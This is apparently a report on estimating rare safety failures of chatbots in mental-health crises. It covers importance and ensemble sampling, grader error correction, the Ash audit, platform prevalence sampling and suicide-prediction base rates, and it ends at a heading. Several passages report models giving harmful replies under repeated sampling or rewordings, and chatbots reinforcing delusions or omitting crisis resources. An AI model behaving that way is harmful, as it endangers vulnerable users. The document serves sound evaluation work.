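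Small samples can be inconclusive even when failures are fairly common. *PresenceBench* (2026) compared an ordinary model setup with one that adapts to the user's state. The adaptive setup had 6 safety failures in 72 cases and the ordinary one had 1 in 72, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.6 percentage points fewer failures with the adaptive setup to 15.7 points more. *PresenceBench* therefore treats the result as a hypothesis to test. If the true rates were the ones observed, a new study would need about 150 cases per setup to have 80% power to detect the difference.

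### Oversampling risky conversations

A developer can concentrate on risky conversations and still estimate the overall failure rate by weighting each graded turn by one divided by its chance of selection. A turn with a 1 in 2 chance counts twice, and a turn with a 1 in 200 chance counts 200 times. Williams and colleagues suggest that future simulations use a version of this method to measure very rare failures.

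Suppose a developer has a million turns, and a detector that takes little compute flags 10,000 of them as risky. There are 50 failures in total, 40 among the flagged turns and 10 among the other 990,000. The developer can grade 10,000 turns and grades 5,000 from each group.

| | Turns | Graded | Weight of each | True failures | Failures found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2 | 40 | 20 |
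| Not flagged | 990,000 | 5,000 | 198 | 10 | 0.05 |

The flagged sample contributes about 20 × 2 = 40 failures to the estimate. About 95% of the time, the other sample contains no failures, and the estimate is around 40 per million. About 5% of the time, it contains one, which adds 198 and brings the estimate to around 238. The method is unbiased because the estimates average 50, the true number, over many repetitions. But a single estimate will nearly always be either somewhat too low or nearly five times the true number, and in the second case one failure accounts for 83% of the total.

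The usual answer of 40 also looks more certain than it is. By the rule of three, finding no failures in 5,000 unflagged turns is consistent with a rate of up to 3 in 5,000, which would mean up to 594 failures across 990,000 turns. The developer therefore knows very little about the unflagged conversations, even though it has measured the flagged ones well.

Oversampling still gives a more precise estimate than random sampling here. Its standard error is about 45 failures per million, compared with about 70 for 10,000 turns chosen at random. Grading more unflagged turns would reduce the standard error further. With these numbers, the best split of the 10,000 is roughly 1,700 flagged turns and 8,300 unflagged ones, even though most failures are among the flagged turns.

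The method requires every turn to have a known, nonzero chance of selection. Hard test sets don't meet this requirement. If a developer collects only conversations that an old model handled badly, all the others have no chance of selection, and weighting can't correct for their absence.

### The chance of a bad reply to one prompt

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may answer the same message well a thousand times and badly the next. Several recent methods estimate the probability of a bad reply to one fixed prompt without generating enormous numbers of replies.

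Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use *importance sampling* in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They alter a model's internal activity to make harmful replies more likely, then sample from the altered model. To correct for the alteration, they weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

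Suppose the original model writes a certain harmful reply once in 10,000 tries and the altered model once in 10. Of 500 replies from the altered model, about 50 are harmful. Each has a weight of 1/1,000, so together they count as 0.05 failures in 500 replies, or 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need about 10,000 replies to produce even one failure on average. In practice, Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, and they generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling.

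Their results also show that testing one reply per request can miss many failures. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it wrote only its most likely reply to each. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. This matters for a popular product because many people may send nearly the same message.

Importance sampling becomes unreliable when the altered model writes some kinds of bad reply less often than the original does. Suppose the original model also writes a second harmful reply once in 10,000 times, but the altered model writes it only once in 100,000. A sample of 500 will almost certainly miss it, and the estimate will be half the true value. If the sample does include it, that one reply has a weight of 10 and raises the estimate to about 100 times the true value. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026),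 in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, describe this problem and try to avoid it by adjusting the altered model's parameters until the event is common but the weights remain stable. They tested events as rare as 1 in a billion on two small models. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million on the smaller model, GPT-2, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of about 16. Estimates this rough would still be enough to distinguish a one-in-a-million problem from a one-in-a-billion one.

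Liu and colleagues use *weighted ensemble sampling*, which leaves the model unaltered. The model writes many replies in parallel, and the method pauses them at intervals. It groups the unfinished replies by signs of where they are heading, then copies replies in groups that have few and drops some from crowded groups. Copies share the weight of the replies they replace, so each group's total weight stays the same. If a group with a weight of 1/100 ends up with ten copies, each has a weight of 1/1,000. The estimate is the total weight of the bad replies. It is unbiased however the replies are grouped, though poor grouping makes it noisier.

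In one test, a tiny story-writing model produced a toxic story about 1.2 times in 100,000. Forty runs of the best-performing variants, with 14,336 samples each, gave averages very close to this. But individual runs had a standard deviation of about 2 in 100,000, larger than the probability being measured, so a developer who ran the method only once could be far off. The method was only about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling.

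A bigger advantage may be that developers can reuse the samples if they broaden their definition of a failure. When Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for a toxic story, estimates from reused samples were about 60% too low for two altered-model methods, but off by only 1–14% for the weighted ensemble. Reusing samples would be useful for crisis conversations, where developers often revise their standards.

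These methods all need a reliable way to judge whether a reply is bad. Angell's, Yang's and the best version of Liu's also need access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't use them on ChatGPT or Claude. Angell and colleagues tested single messages and note that applying their method to whole conversations would require a simulated user. The estimate would then also depend on how realistic that user was.

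### From one prompt to all users

The failure rate in production traffic is the chance of a bad reply averaged over every message users send. A model fails on average 5 times per 100,000 messages if 10 of those messages each have a 50% chance of a bad reply and the rest have none, or if every message has a 1 in 20,000 chance.

The methods for single prompts are much more useful in the second case. A developer could draw 1,000 random messages, estimate the risk of each, and get a good answer. In the first case, the 1,000 messages have only about a 10% chance of including any of the dangerous ones. The estimates for the other messages will all be zero, however precise they are. Mishandled crisis conversations are probably closer to the first case, since most messages have nothing to do with suicide or delusions.

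Even small changes in wording can affect how often a model fails. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request, the chance of a harmful reply from Microsoft's Phi-4 was less than 1 in a million, but for the worst of 25 rewordings it was 19%. A failure rate estimated from one phrasing is therefore a poor guide to the rate for users who phrase the same request differently.

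For this reason, multiplying a test result by the number of users is often misleading. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates expected failures as the number of queries times the measured failure probability, and points out that models with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold at scale. The multiplication is correct, but the result applies to real use only if the test prompts resemble what users send. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate rare behavior across a range of prompts without access to a model's internals. Because a computer generates those prompts by a fixed rule, they state that their results don't estimate how common the behavior is in deployment.

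In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast the worst case instead. They estimate the probability of a bad reply for each of, say, 1,000 test prompts, and use the ten riskiest to predict how risky the worst of 100,000 prompts will be. They convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of prompts with higher scores. They then extend the line to predict the risk for rarer prompts.

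In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, the method's forecasts of the worst prompt's risk were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, and that the pattern among the ten riskiest test prompts continues among prompts too rare to appear in the test. If the most dangerous crisis conversations are of a kind that the test doesn't contain, the method won't predict them.

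Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one bad reply across many prompts, which can be high even when no single prompt is very risky. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 risk, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets a bad reply. This measure is useful for a failure that must never happen, such as helping someone make a weapon. For self-harm failures in a product with billions of messages, the chance would be practically 100% before and after any realistic improvement, so developers still need the failure rate.

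These estimators can err in either direction. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tested several on very small models, for outputs with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Methods that searched for inputs that produce these outputs often found none and estimated zero, while another method tended to overestimate. Which method is better depends on how much harm each error would do. Before releasing a model to people who may be suicidal, a developer should probably prefer an estimate that is too high, because a false zero would make the model look safe.

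## Auditing live conversations with an imperfect grader

Once a model is in use, its developer can look for failures in real conversations instead of forecasting them. But finding a failure that happens five times in 100,000 turns means checking far more replies than people can read, so live audits usually divide the work:

1. An automated grader screens the traffic and flags conversations that look bad.
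2. People, preferably clinicians, read the flagged conversations and discard the false alarms.
3. People also read a random sample of the conversations that the grader did not flag, to find out what it missed.

The results mean very little without the third step, though a busy team may be tempted to skip it because nearly all of those conversations are fine and reviewing them is tedious. Suppose a grader screens a million conversations and flags 1,000, and clinicians confirm 400 of those as failures. The first two steps would produce these same numbers whether the grader had a sensitivity of 95% and missed about 21 of 421 failures, or had a sensitivity of 20% and missed 1,600 of 2,000.

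The clinicians can tell the two cases apart by reading unflagged conversations. The next table shows what they could conclude, by the rule of three, if they read some of the 999,000 unflagged conversations and found no failures.

| Unflagged conversations read | Failures the grader could still have missed | Lowest plausible sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 3,000 | 12% |
| 7,500 | about 400 | 50% |
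| 67,500 | about 44 | 90% |

Proving that a grader is very good requires reading many conversations, but 7,500 would be more than enough to reveal the bad grader, since they would contain about 12 failures it missed.

Facebook has long had the same problem with banned posts. Its systems found more than 97% of the hate speech it removed in 2021 before any user reported it. But Facebook (2021) pointed out that this rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing", because it excludes posts that nobody found or reported.

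When a grader flags nothing in a crisis conversation, we have another reason to doubt the result. The grader is also a language model, so it may well miss hints that are too subtle for the chatbot. If so, the grader is weakest on exactly the conversations in which the chatbot fails.

### Correcting for the grader's errors

The replies that a grader flags are a mixture of real failures and good replies that it got wrong:

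measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that grade other models. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the formula works only if the grader is better than guessing. Otherwise, its denominator is zero or negative.

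Suppose a model fails 5 times per 100,000 turns, and the grader has 90% sensitivity and 99.99% specificity. On average, the grader catches 4.5 of the 5 failures and wrongly flags about 10 other turns, so the measured rate is about 14.5 per 100,000, nearly three times the true rate. A model that never failed would still have a measured rate of about 10. The correction subtracts the 10 false alarms and divides the remaining 4.5 by 0.9, which gives the true rate of 5.

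In practice, nobody knows the specificity that precisely. Assuming 99.995% would give a corrected rate of 10.6 per 100,000, while assuming 99.985% would give a rate slightly below zero. Measuring specificity precisely takes an enormous number of human labels. If people checked a million good replies, they would find about 100 false alarms, and the false alarm rate could still be from 8 to 12 per 100,000 within the margin of error. The corrected failure rate could then be from 2.8 to 7.2 per 100,000.

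Having people read the flagged turns takes much less work. A million turns produce about 145 flags, and 45 confirmed failures remain after reviewers discard the 100 false alarms. Dividing 45 by the sensitivity of 90% gives 50 failures per million turns, or 5 per 100,000. This estimate no longer depends on the grader's specificity, but it still depends on its sensitivity, which is measured using the random sample of unflagged conversations.

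Human reviewers make mistakes as well. If they wrongly see a failure in 1% of good replies, they add only about one false case to the 45 confirmed ones. But in a random sample of 7,500 good, unflagged conversations, the same reviewers would wrongly find 75 failures, which would make the grader look far worse than it is. Second opinions are therefore most valuable in the unflagged sample. The notes to Meta's *precision metric*, which measures how often the company is right to act against a post, describe a common arrangement in which two people may review an item and, if they disagree, a third decides.

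### OpenAI's two mental health figures

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 10 messages per 100,000 show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Williams and colleagues measured 5.2 disallowed mental health replies per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4. Dividing the second rate by the first gives 52%, but this is not a reliable estimate of how often the model gives a bad reply to such messages.

The data don't support that alarming conclusion. OpenAI rounded its estimate, so the ratio could be anything from 35% to an impossible 104%.

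The two figures also measure different things. Williams and colleagues count any reply that reinforces delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs, while the October figure covers messages with possible signs of an emergency, and OpenAI describes isolated delusions as a less severe signal. So a reply that endorses one odd paranoid belief could be among the 5.2 even though the message that prompted it was not among the 10. OpenAI doesn't say whether "messages" includes ChatGPT's own. If it does, 10 per 100,000 messages is roughly 20 per 100,000 user messages, and the ratio falls to 26%. The failure rate also comes from a filtered part of the traffic and covers only the Thinking models.

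The 5.2 is a raw count of the grader's flags, uncorrected for its errors. Williams and colleagues describe their graders as validated but possibly imperfect, and they don't give a sensitivity or specificity for this one. False alarms can't outnumber flags, so the specificity must be at least about 99.995%, which is higher than in the example above. Even so, a specificity of 99.996% would mean that 4 of the 5.2 are false alarms, and with 90% sensitivity the true rate would be 1.3. If the grader raised no false alarms but caught only half of the failures, the true rate would be 10.4.

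The comparison is still useful as a rough check. The two figures are similar in size, so there is no sign that either is wrong by a factor of a hundred. OpenAI's later forecasts for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, of 20 to 30 mental health failures per 100,000 turns, fail the same check. A model can't mishandle more messages of a certain kind than it receives, so either those failures include replies to messages that the October estimate left out, or the messages it counted had become much more common.

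To find out how often a model fails people in crisis, an auditor has to identify the crises and the failures in the same set of conversations.

### The Ash audit

*Beyond Simulations* describes such an audit of Ash, a mental health support chatbot built by Slingshot AI. Four of the study's six authors work for Slingshot AI, and the company partly funded the work of a fifth, so the company was largely checking its own product. The transcripts are private, so outsiders can't repeat the check.

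Ash has two safeguards. The chatbot is supposed to offer crisis resources, such as a hotline number, when a user seems to be at risk. A separate safety classifier also scans the user's messages and shows a banner with resources. The audit counted a failure only when a user at risk got neither, so a cold or clumsy reply would have counted as a success if it included a hotline number.

The team drew 10,000 random conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 more from December, all from users who had agreed to share their data for research. A language model read each conversation four times and judged whether the user showed signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. It did not judge the quality of the replies. Two psychologists then read the conversations that the grader had flagged but the safety classifier had missed, and a third settled disagreements.

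| | September | December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Readings that had to raise a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | |
| Flagged by the grader | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Already caught by the safety classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Sent to clinicians | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Confirmed as suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| No crisis resources given | 3 | 0 | 3 |

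The classifier had therefore missed at least 80 real cases, and Ash offered resources in 77 of them. One user, for example, had given Ash a private code of shapes and colors for thoughts of self-harm. When the user later wrote only in that code, the classifier missed it, but Ash recognized the code and offered help.

All three failures involved self-harm without suicidal thoughts, and none was completely callous. In one, Ash persuaded the user to promise to contact another person but gave no hotline number.

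The team made the flagging rule stricter in December because the September rule had produced more false alarms than the clinicians could keep up with. The September data suggest that the stricter rule missed few failures. The grader had flagged 318 of that month's conversations in only one or two readings, and none of those turned out to be a failure.

The study's headline failure rate is 0.38%, or 3 of 800 conversations. This is hard to interpret because the 800 include 264 conversations in which the clinicians found no crisis and 456 that they never read. The study's methods section defines the main measure as a share of confirmed cases. Dividing by the 80 confirmed cases gives 3.75%, which is ten times as high. That figure is too high for Ash as a whole, though, because it leaves out every crisis that the classifier caught.

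### What the 600 random conversations showed

In the most valuable part of the audit, clinicians read a random sample of 600 of the 20,000 conversations without seeing the grader's or the classifier's results. They found 6 conversations with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The grader, using the December rule, flagged 11, including all 6. Its PPV was 6 out of 11, or 55%, and its specificity was 589 out of 594, or 99.2%. Ash had offered crisis resources in all 6.

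The grader caught 6 out of 6 crises, a sensitivity of 100%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval goes down to 54%. The 589 conversations that the grader did not flag contained no crises. By the rule of three, up to about 0.5% of all unflagged conversations could be crises, or around 100 in the full set of 20,000.

*Beyond Simulations* also uses the sample to put an upper bound on the failure rate. There were no failures in 600 conversations, so at most about 0.50% of all conversations are failures. This bound is correct but less reassuring than it sounds, because only about 1% of the conversations involved a crisis. A chatbot that failed in half of all crises would fail in only 0.50% of conversations.

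A person in crisis would want to know the bound per crisis conversation. Here, the sample contains 6 cases and no failures. The rule of three is inaccurate for such small numbers, but the exact calculation is easy:

(1 − p)^6 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 0.39

The random sample alone therefore can't rule out that Ash fails to offer resources in as many as 39% of crisis conversations. Lowering this upper bound to 1% would take about 300 crisis conversations without a failure. At a rate of 1 crisis conversation in 100, clinicians would have to read about 30,000 random conversations to find that many.

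Meta has published a similar pair of figures for Facebook and Instagram. It wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content on the two platforms in one quarter, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). But its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the precision of its enforcement on Facebook in mid-2026 at around 91%, so about 9% of its actions there were mistakes. The figures cover slightly different periods, but they differ mainly because nearly all content is never a candidate for removal, just as nearly all conversations involve no crisis.

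Combining the random sample with the rest of the audit gives a better estimate for Ash than 39%. If 1% of the 20,000 conversations involve a crisis, there were about 200 crises, and the 3 failures found in the audit give a failure rate of 1.5%. The number of crises could plausibly range from the 80 confirmed to about 430, which would put the failure rate between 0.7% and 3.75% if the grader missed no failures. At the low end of the grader's sensitivity, the study's estimate is about 5.5 failures instead of 3. That could still be too low if the grader misses failures more often than it misses other crises.

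Ash probably offered resources in the great majority of crises, at least among users who agreed to share their data. According to the study, a sample of 600 can miss rare but dangerous kinds of failure.

The sample also shows that the correction formula can be unreliable with real data. In December, the grader flagged 2.24% of conversations. Correcting for the measured sensitivity and specificity gives a crisis rate of 1.4%, or about 140 conversations in that batch. But the 95% interval for the specificity runs from 98.1% to 99.7%. The low end would give about 35 crisis conversations and the high end about 195.

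### Getting more out of human labels

Human labels are the expensive part of any audit, so statisticians have looked for ways to combine a small number of them with a large number of automated grades. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the correction formula and add a margin of error that reflects both the size of the graded sample and the uncertainty about the grader:

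variance of the corrected rate ≈ [V(measured rate) + (1 − true rate)² × V(specificity) + (true rate)² × V(sensitivity)] ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

Here *V* is the variance of each estimate. Many developers report the raw score without such a margin. In simulations with a mediocre grader, Lee and colleagues found that an interval around the raw score almost never contained the true value, while their own interval contained it about 95% of the time.

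When failures are rare, most of the labels should go to good replies. Under the formula, if the true rate is 5 per 100,000, an error in the specificity carries over almost in full to the estimated failure rate, while an error in the sensitivity barely changes it. For the grader in the earlier example, the best split is several hundred labeled good replies for every labeled failing one.

Lee and colleagues also give a criterion for when to ignore the grader and estimate the failure rate from human labels alone. It depends on the grader's error rates and on how common failures are. For failures that occur 5 times per 100,000 conversations, a grader with 90% sensitivity is worth using only if it raises fewer than about 3.6 false alarms per 100,000. With 10 false alarms, human labels alone would give a more precise estimate. This criterion applies when people label a random sample, not when they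 read the conversations the grader flags and remove the false alarms. Graders can also fall short when the outcome is common. None of the seven that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two replies, was good enough to beat human labels alone, although one was on an easier benchmark.

The correction still works when failures are much more common in the labeled set than in real traffic, as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. This helps with crisis conversations because a developer can measure sensitivity on a collection with hundreds of failures instead of waiting for them to turn up in a random sample. But these rates may well differ between the labeled set and real traffic. If the labeled set is full of blatant failures, the grader will look more sensitive than it is on subtle ones.

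A newer family of methods, *prediction-powered inference*, avoids estimating the grader's sensitivity and specificity. It starts from the failure rate in a random sample that people have labeled, then adjusts it by comparing the grader's results on that sample with its results on all the traffic. If the grader flags 20 replies per 100,000 in the sample but only 14.5 overall, the sample probably contains more failures than usual, so the method lowers the estimate. One version, PPI++, makes a smaller adjustment when the grader is poor. These methods still depend on people having labeled some failures, and a random sample of 10,000 replies would contain at least one only about 40% of the time.

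Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that PPI++ performs better than the classic correction when graders are bad. But it needs new human labels for each model, whereas the classic correction lets a developer measure the grader's error rates once and reuse them. Fiedler shows that reusing them is risky. In one test, two models answered the same biology questions, and the graders were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other. When Fiedler corrected both scores with the same error rates, the better model appeared worse, and the margin of error made this wrong result look reliable.

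The same thing could easily happen with crisis conversations. Suppose the grader catches 90% of failures. The old model fails 5 times per 100,000 turns and the grader adds 10 false alarms, so the measured rate is 4.5 + 10 = 14.5. The new model fails 6 times, but its plainer style triggers only 5 false alarms, so the measured rate is 5.4 + 5 = 10.4. If the developer subtracts the old model's 10 false alarms from both rates and divides by 0.9, failures seem to fall from 5 to 0.4 per 100,000, when they rose by a fifth.

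For rare failures, the developer has to compare the models' false alarm rates directly, which in practice means having people read each model's flags. Fiedler recommends checking sensitivity + specificity − 1 separately for each model, and being wary if it is low or differs between them. This is good advice for common outcomes, but it wouldn't help here because the value is about 0.90 for both models and differs only in the fifth decimal place.

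### How social platforms sample what people see

Social media companies have been measuring rare violations for years. Facebook's main statistic is *prevalence*, the share of all content views that were views of banned content. Facebook (2019) compares it to measuring the concentration of a pollutant in the air. The company samples what people see, whether or not it was flagged, and reviewers label the banned content in the sample. When *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (2023) examined the practice, only Facebook, YouTube and Snap appeared to publish such figures, and Facebook's exact method was still unclear.

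Pinterest has described its method in much more detail in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026). The system has run daily for over a year. Each post's chance of selection is proportional to its number of views times a risk score from an existing safety model. A small minimum ensures that any post can be selected, including those the safety model rates as harmless. A language model labels the selected posts, and the final estimate weights each one to correct for its chance of selection.

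Sampling by the risk scores as well as views made violating posts 6 to 11 times as common in the samples as sampling by views alone. In a simulation, using the scores cut the margin of error by about 46%. But relying on them too heavily made the margin almost three times as wide as using them moderately, because an occasional violation with a low score then gets a very large weight.

Pinterest's grader also makes errors, and because violations are so rare, Dobi and colleagues tune it mainly to avoid false alarms. As a rule of thumb, they apply the Rogan–Gladen correction once the false alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. In the example with 5 real failures and 10 false alarms per 100,000, the false alarm rate is more than two thirds of the measured rate.

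The team measures the grader's error rates on a random part of the same sample, because its mistakes may be concentrated in posts that are risky or widely seen. This sensibly addresses the problem with hard test sets, and a chatbot developer could do the same. The team treats a sudden rise in the measured rate as suspect at first, so it runs the grader again on the same posts and has experts check those that affect the estimate most.

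Between two quarters of 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%, an increase of about half. Meta attributes this to better training and new procedures for the reviewers who label the samples, so users may have been seeing no more nudity than before. If a chatbot company gave its clinicians clearer instructions, its measured failure rate could rise or fall by a similar amount. Relabeling some old conversations under the new instructions would show how much of the change was real. Meta has since begun to use AI tools to measure prevalence, which could shift its figures again.

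Chatbot audits raise a privacy problem that platform audits mostly don't, because strangers have to read a random sample of unflagged private chats, almost all of which went fine. Slingshot AI and OpenAI sampled only users who had agreed to share their conversations, so nobody knows whether users who refuse are in crisis more often or whether the models treat them worse.

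## What suicide-prediction research found about false positives

Clinicians who read a flagged conversation can usually decide whether the user was in crisis, but not whether the user will later die by suicide. Psychiatrists have tried to predict suicide since at least the 1960s, using interviews, questionnaires, hospital records and, more recently, machine learning. Nearly everyone they flag survives, and they miss around half of the people who die by suicide.

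### Pokorny's 4,800 patients

The classic study is the psychiatrist Alex Pokorny's *Prediction of suicide in psychiatric patients* (1983). He followed 4,800 consecutive patients admitted to the psychiatric service of a Veterans Administration hospital in Houston and rated them on a wide range of instruments, including most of those that earlier researchers had linked to suicide. *Pokorny's complaint* (Nielssen, Wallace and Large, 2017) gives the results after five years.

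| Pokorny's rating | Patients | Died by suicide | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 803 | 30 | 3.7% |
| Lower risk | 3,997 | 37 | 0.9% |
| All | 4,800 | 67 | 1.4% |

The ratings contained some information, since the high-risk patients died by suicide at four times the rate of the others. But 773 of the 803 high-risk patients did not die by suicide (a PPV of 3.7%), and more than half of the deaths were in the lower-risk group (a sensitivity of 45%). Specificity was 84%.

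Pokorny also tried single questions, combined scores and a series of statistical formulas, but all of them missed many cases and raised too many false alarms. The misses bothered him less, because he thought a test that caught only half of future suicides would be very helpful if it flagged nobody else. But his tests would label up to a quarter of patients as future suicides when only 1% to 5% were, and he called using them "simply not feasible".

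Later studies that followed patients forward in time had similar results. Nielssen and colleagues describe a study of 1,906 patients with mood disorders in which none of the 46 who died by suicide were in the group the researchers had predicted to be at high risk. Among high-risk psychiatric inpatients in Denmark, 0.14% died by suicide, as did 0.5% of high-risk patients in three English counties who had come to an emergency department after self-harm.

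The US Army had far richer data. Its researchers applied machine learning to the records of 53,769 psychiatric hospital admissions of soldiers and identified the 5% with the highest predicted risk. Suicide in the following year was 22 times as common in this group as in the rest, a very strong result for this field. Yet only 1.3% of the group died by suicide, and nearly half of all the suicides were outside it.

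### Scales and risk factors

Carter, Milner and colleagues (2017) pooled studies of scales that sort patients by risk in *Predicting suicidal behaviours using clinical instruments*. The positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of patients rated high-risk who went on to have the predicted outcome, was 5.5% for suicide and 26.3% for self-harm, which is much more common than suicide. They concluded that no high-risk classification was clinically useful.

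Some of the scales in their collection weren't designed to predict suicide, though. Whiting and Fazel (2019), in *How accurate are suicide risk prediction models?*, point out that of its 36 psychological scales, six measured depression, anxiety or intense emotion, two were personality inventories and one screened for drug misuse. A poor result for these is little evidence about tools designed to predict suicide, but those tools haven't done much better. Riblet, Matsunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Tools to Detect Risk of Death by Suicide*, reviewed 31 purpose-built instruments and found that most were no use for detecting risk or for ruling it out.

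Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues (2017), in *Risk Factors for Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors*, examined the risk factors used in such scales by pooling fifty years of studies that followed people over time. Their analysis and a related review by Ribeiro found that even the best-established risk factors improve prediction only marginally over chance. Predictive accuracy is often measured by the *AUC*, the probability that a score ranks a random person who goes on to have the outcome above a random person who doesn't, which is 0.5 for a coin flip and 1 for a perfect score. Whiting and Fazel report that a history of suicidal thoughts or self-injury, probably the first thing most people would ask about, has an AUC of only 0.61 for a later attempt and 0.59 for death by suicide.

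Combining risk factors helps somewhat. Corke, Mullin and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models*, pooled 102 models that either combined risk factors or relied on clinicians' judgment, covering 20 million people and about 107,000 suicides. Pooled sensitivity was 44% and specificity was 84%, almost the same as Pokorny's 1983 results from one hospital's patients. The PPV was 2.8% in the studies that allowed an estimate. Newer models were no stronger than older ones.

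### Machine learning and the base rate

Belsher, Smolenski and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths*, reviewed 64 models from 17 studies with more than 14 million participants. Most models had good overall accuracy, at 0.80 or higher, but for suicide deaths the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who died by suicide, was 1% or less in most models.

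Both results can be true because the accuracy figure is an AUC, which measures how often a model gives a higher risk score to a person who died than to one who didn't. In a clinic, people who didn't die may outnumber those who did by thousands to one, so even if the model flags only a small share of them, these false positives can far outnumber the true cases.

Belsher and colleagues also simulated the models' use in health systems, with base rates taken from population-wide estimates of suicide. The PPV stayed very low as they varied their assumptions about the population and the assessment. They concluded that the models' accuracy in predicting a future event was "near 0".

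That conclusion is easy to misread because the models predict a raised risk of suicide, not a death. Flagged patients who survive can fairly be called "false positives" only if the flag was a prediction that they would die. HCPLive's report on the review treats it as one, stating that 99 of every 100 people "predicted to die by suicide will not". *Suicide Predictions*, a digest by the advocacy group PsychRights, goes further and describes more than 93% of the people flagged in Corke's studies as "actually at low risk for suicide", but surviving doesn't show that someone was at low risk. If a doctor correctly tells 803 patients that each has a 3.7% chance of dying by suicide, about 773 of them will survive, and the doctor will have made no mistake.

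The largest recent review, *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025), covers 53 studies, 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. For suicide, the pooled sensitivity was 45%, the specificity 95% and the positive predictive value (PPV) 6%.

Spittal and colleagues also calculated how the PPV depends on the base rate. They describe an algorithm by its *likelihood ratio*, which is sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity). A ratio of 10 means that a flag is ten times as likely for someone who will have the outcome as for someone who won't. The algorithms in the review had pooled ratios of 6.5 to 9.9, so the middle column below slightly overstates their performance, and the last column shows performance far beyond what most achieve.

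| Outcome within a year | Base rate | PPV, likelihood ratio 10 | PPV, likelihood ratio 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, general population | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Suicide after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 5% | 20% |
| Self-harm, general population | 1.5% | 13% | 43% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% | 51% |
| Self-harm after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 6.5% | 41% | 78% |
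| Self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% | 91% |

Carter and colleagues summed this up as "Prevalence imposes a ceiling on PPV." This describes any test with realistic error rates well, though a perfect test would have no such ceiling.

The base rate also explains most of the gap between the 6% from Spittal and colleagues and the 1% from Belsher and colleagues. The 6% applies if 0.7% of people die by suicide within a year, 70 times the rate in the general population. In five of the twelve studies that contributed to the pooled accuracy figures, the PPV was 0.3%.

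Forecasts over shorter periods would be more useful to a clinic but have lower base rates. About 6.5% of people harm themselves within a year of leaving a psychiatric hospital, compared with 2.1% within four weeks. For an algorithm with a likelihood ratio of 20, shortening the forecast from a year to four weeks lowers the PPV from 58% to 30%.

Study design can make prediction look easier than it is. Some studies compare people known to have harmed themselves with people who didn't. Algorithms identified 82% of self-harm cases in these studies, but 46% in studies that followed a whole group of patients.

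Spittal and colleagues may be slightly harsh in concluding that the new algorithms are no better than the old scales. With 95% specificity and the same sensitivity, Pokorny would have flagged about 267 patients instead of 803, and 11% of them would have died by suicide instead of 3.7%. But the newer studies cover different populations, and Corke and colleagues found that a model's strength depends partly on which patients are studied, so the improvement may not be real.

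More elaborate modeling doesn't seem to help. Shortreed, Walker and colleagues (2023), in *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors*, found that it did not improve suicide prediction from health records. The models in narrower reviews also have decent AUCs without solving the problem. Wen, Luo and Wang (2026), in *Can machine learning predict non-suicidal self-injury?*, found a pooled AUC of 0.83. For non-suicidal self-injury in young people, *Predictive Performance of Machine Learning for Suicide in Adolescents* reports a sensitivity of 51%, so the models missed about half the cases even though self-injury is more common than suicide.

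### Deaths without a warning

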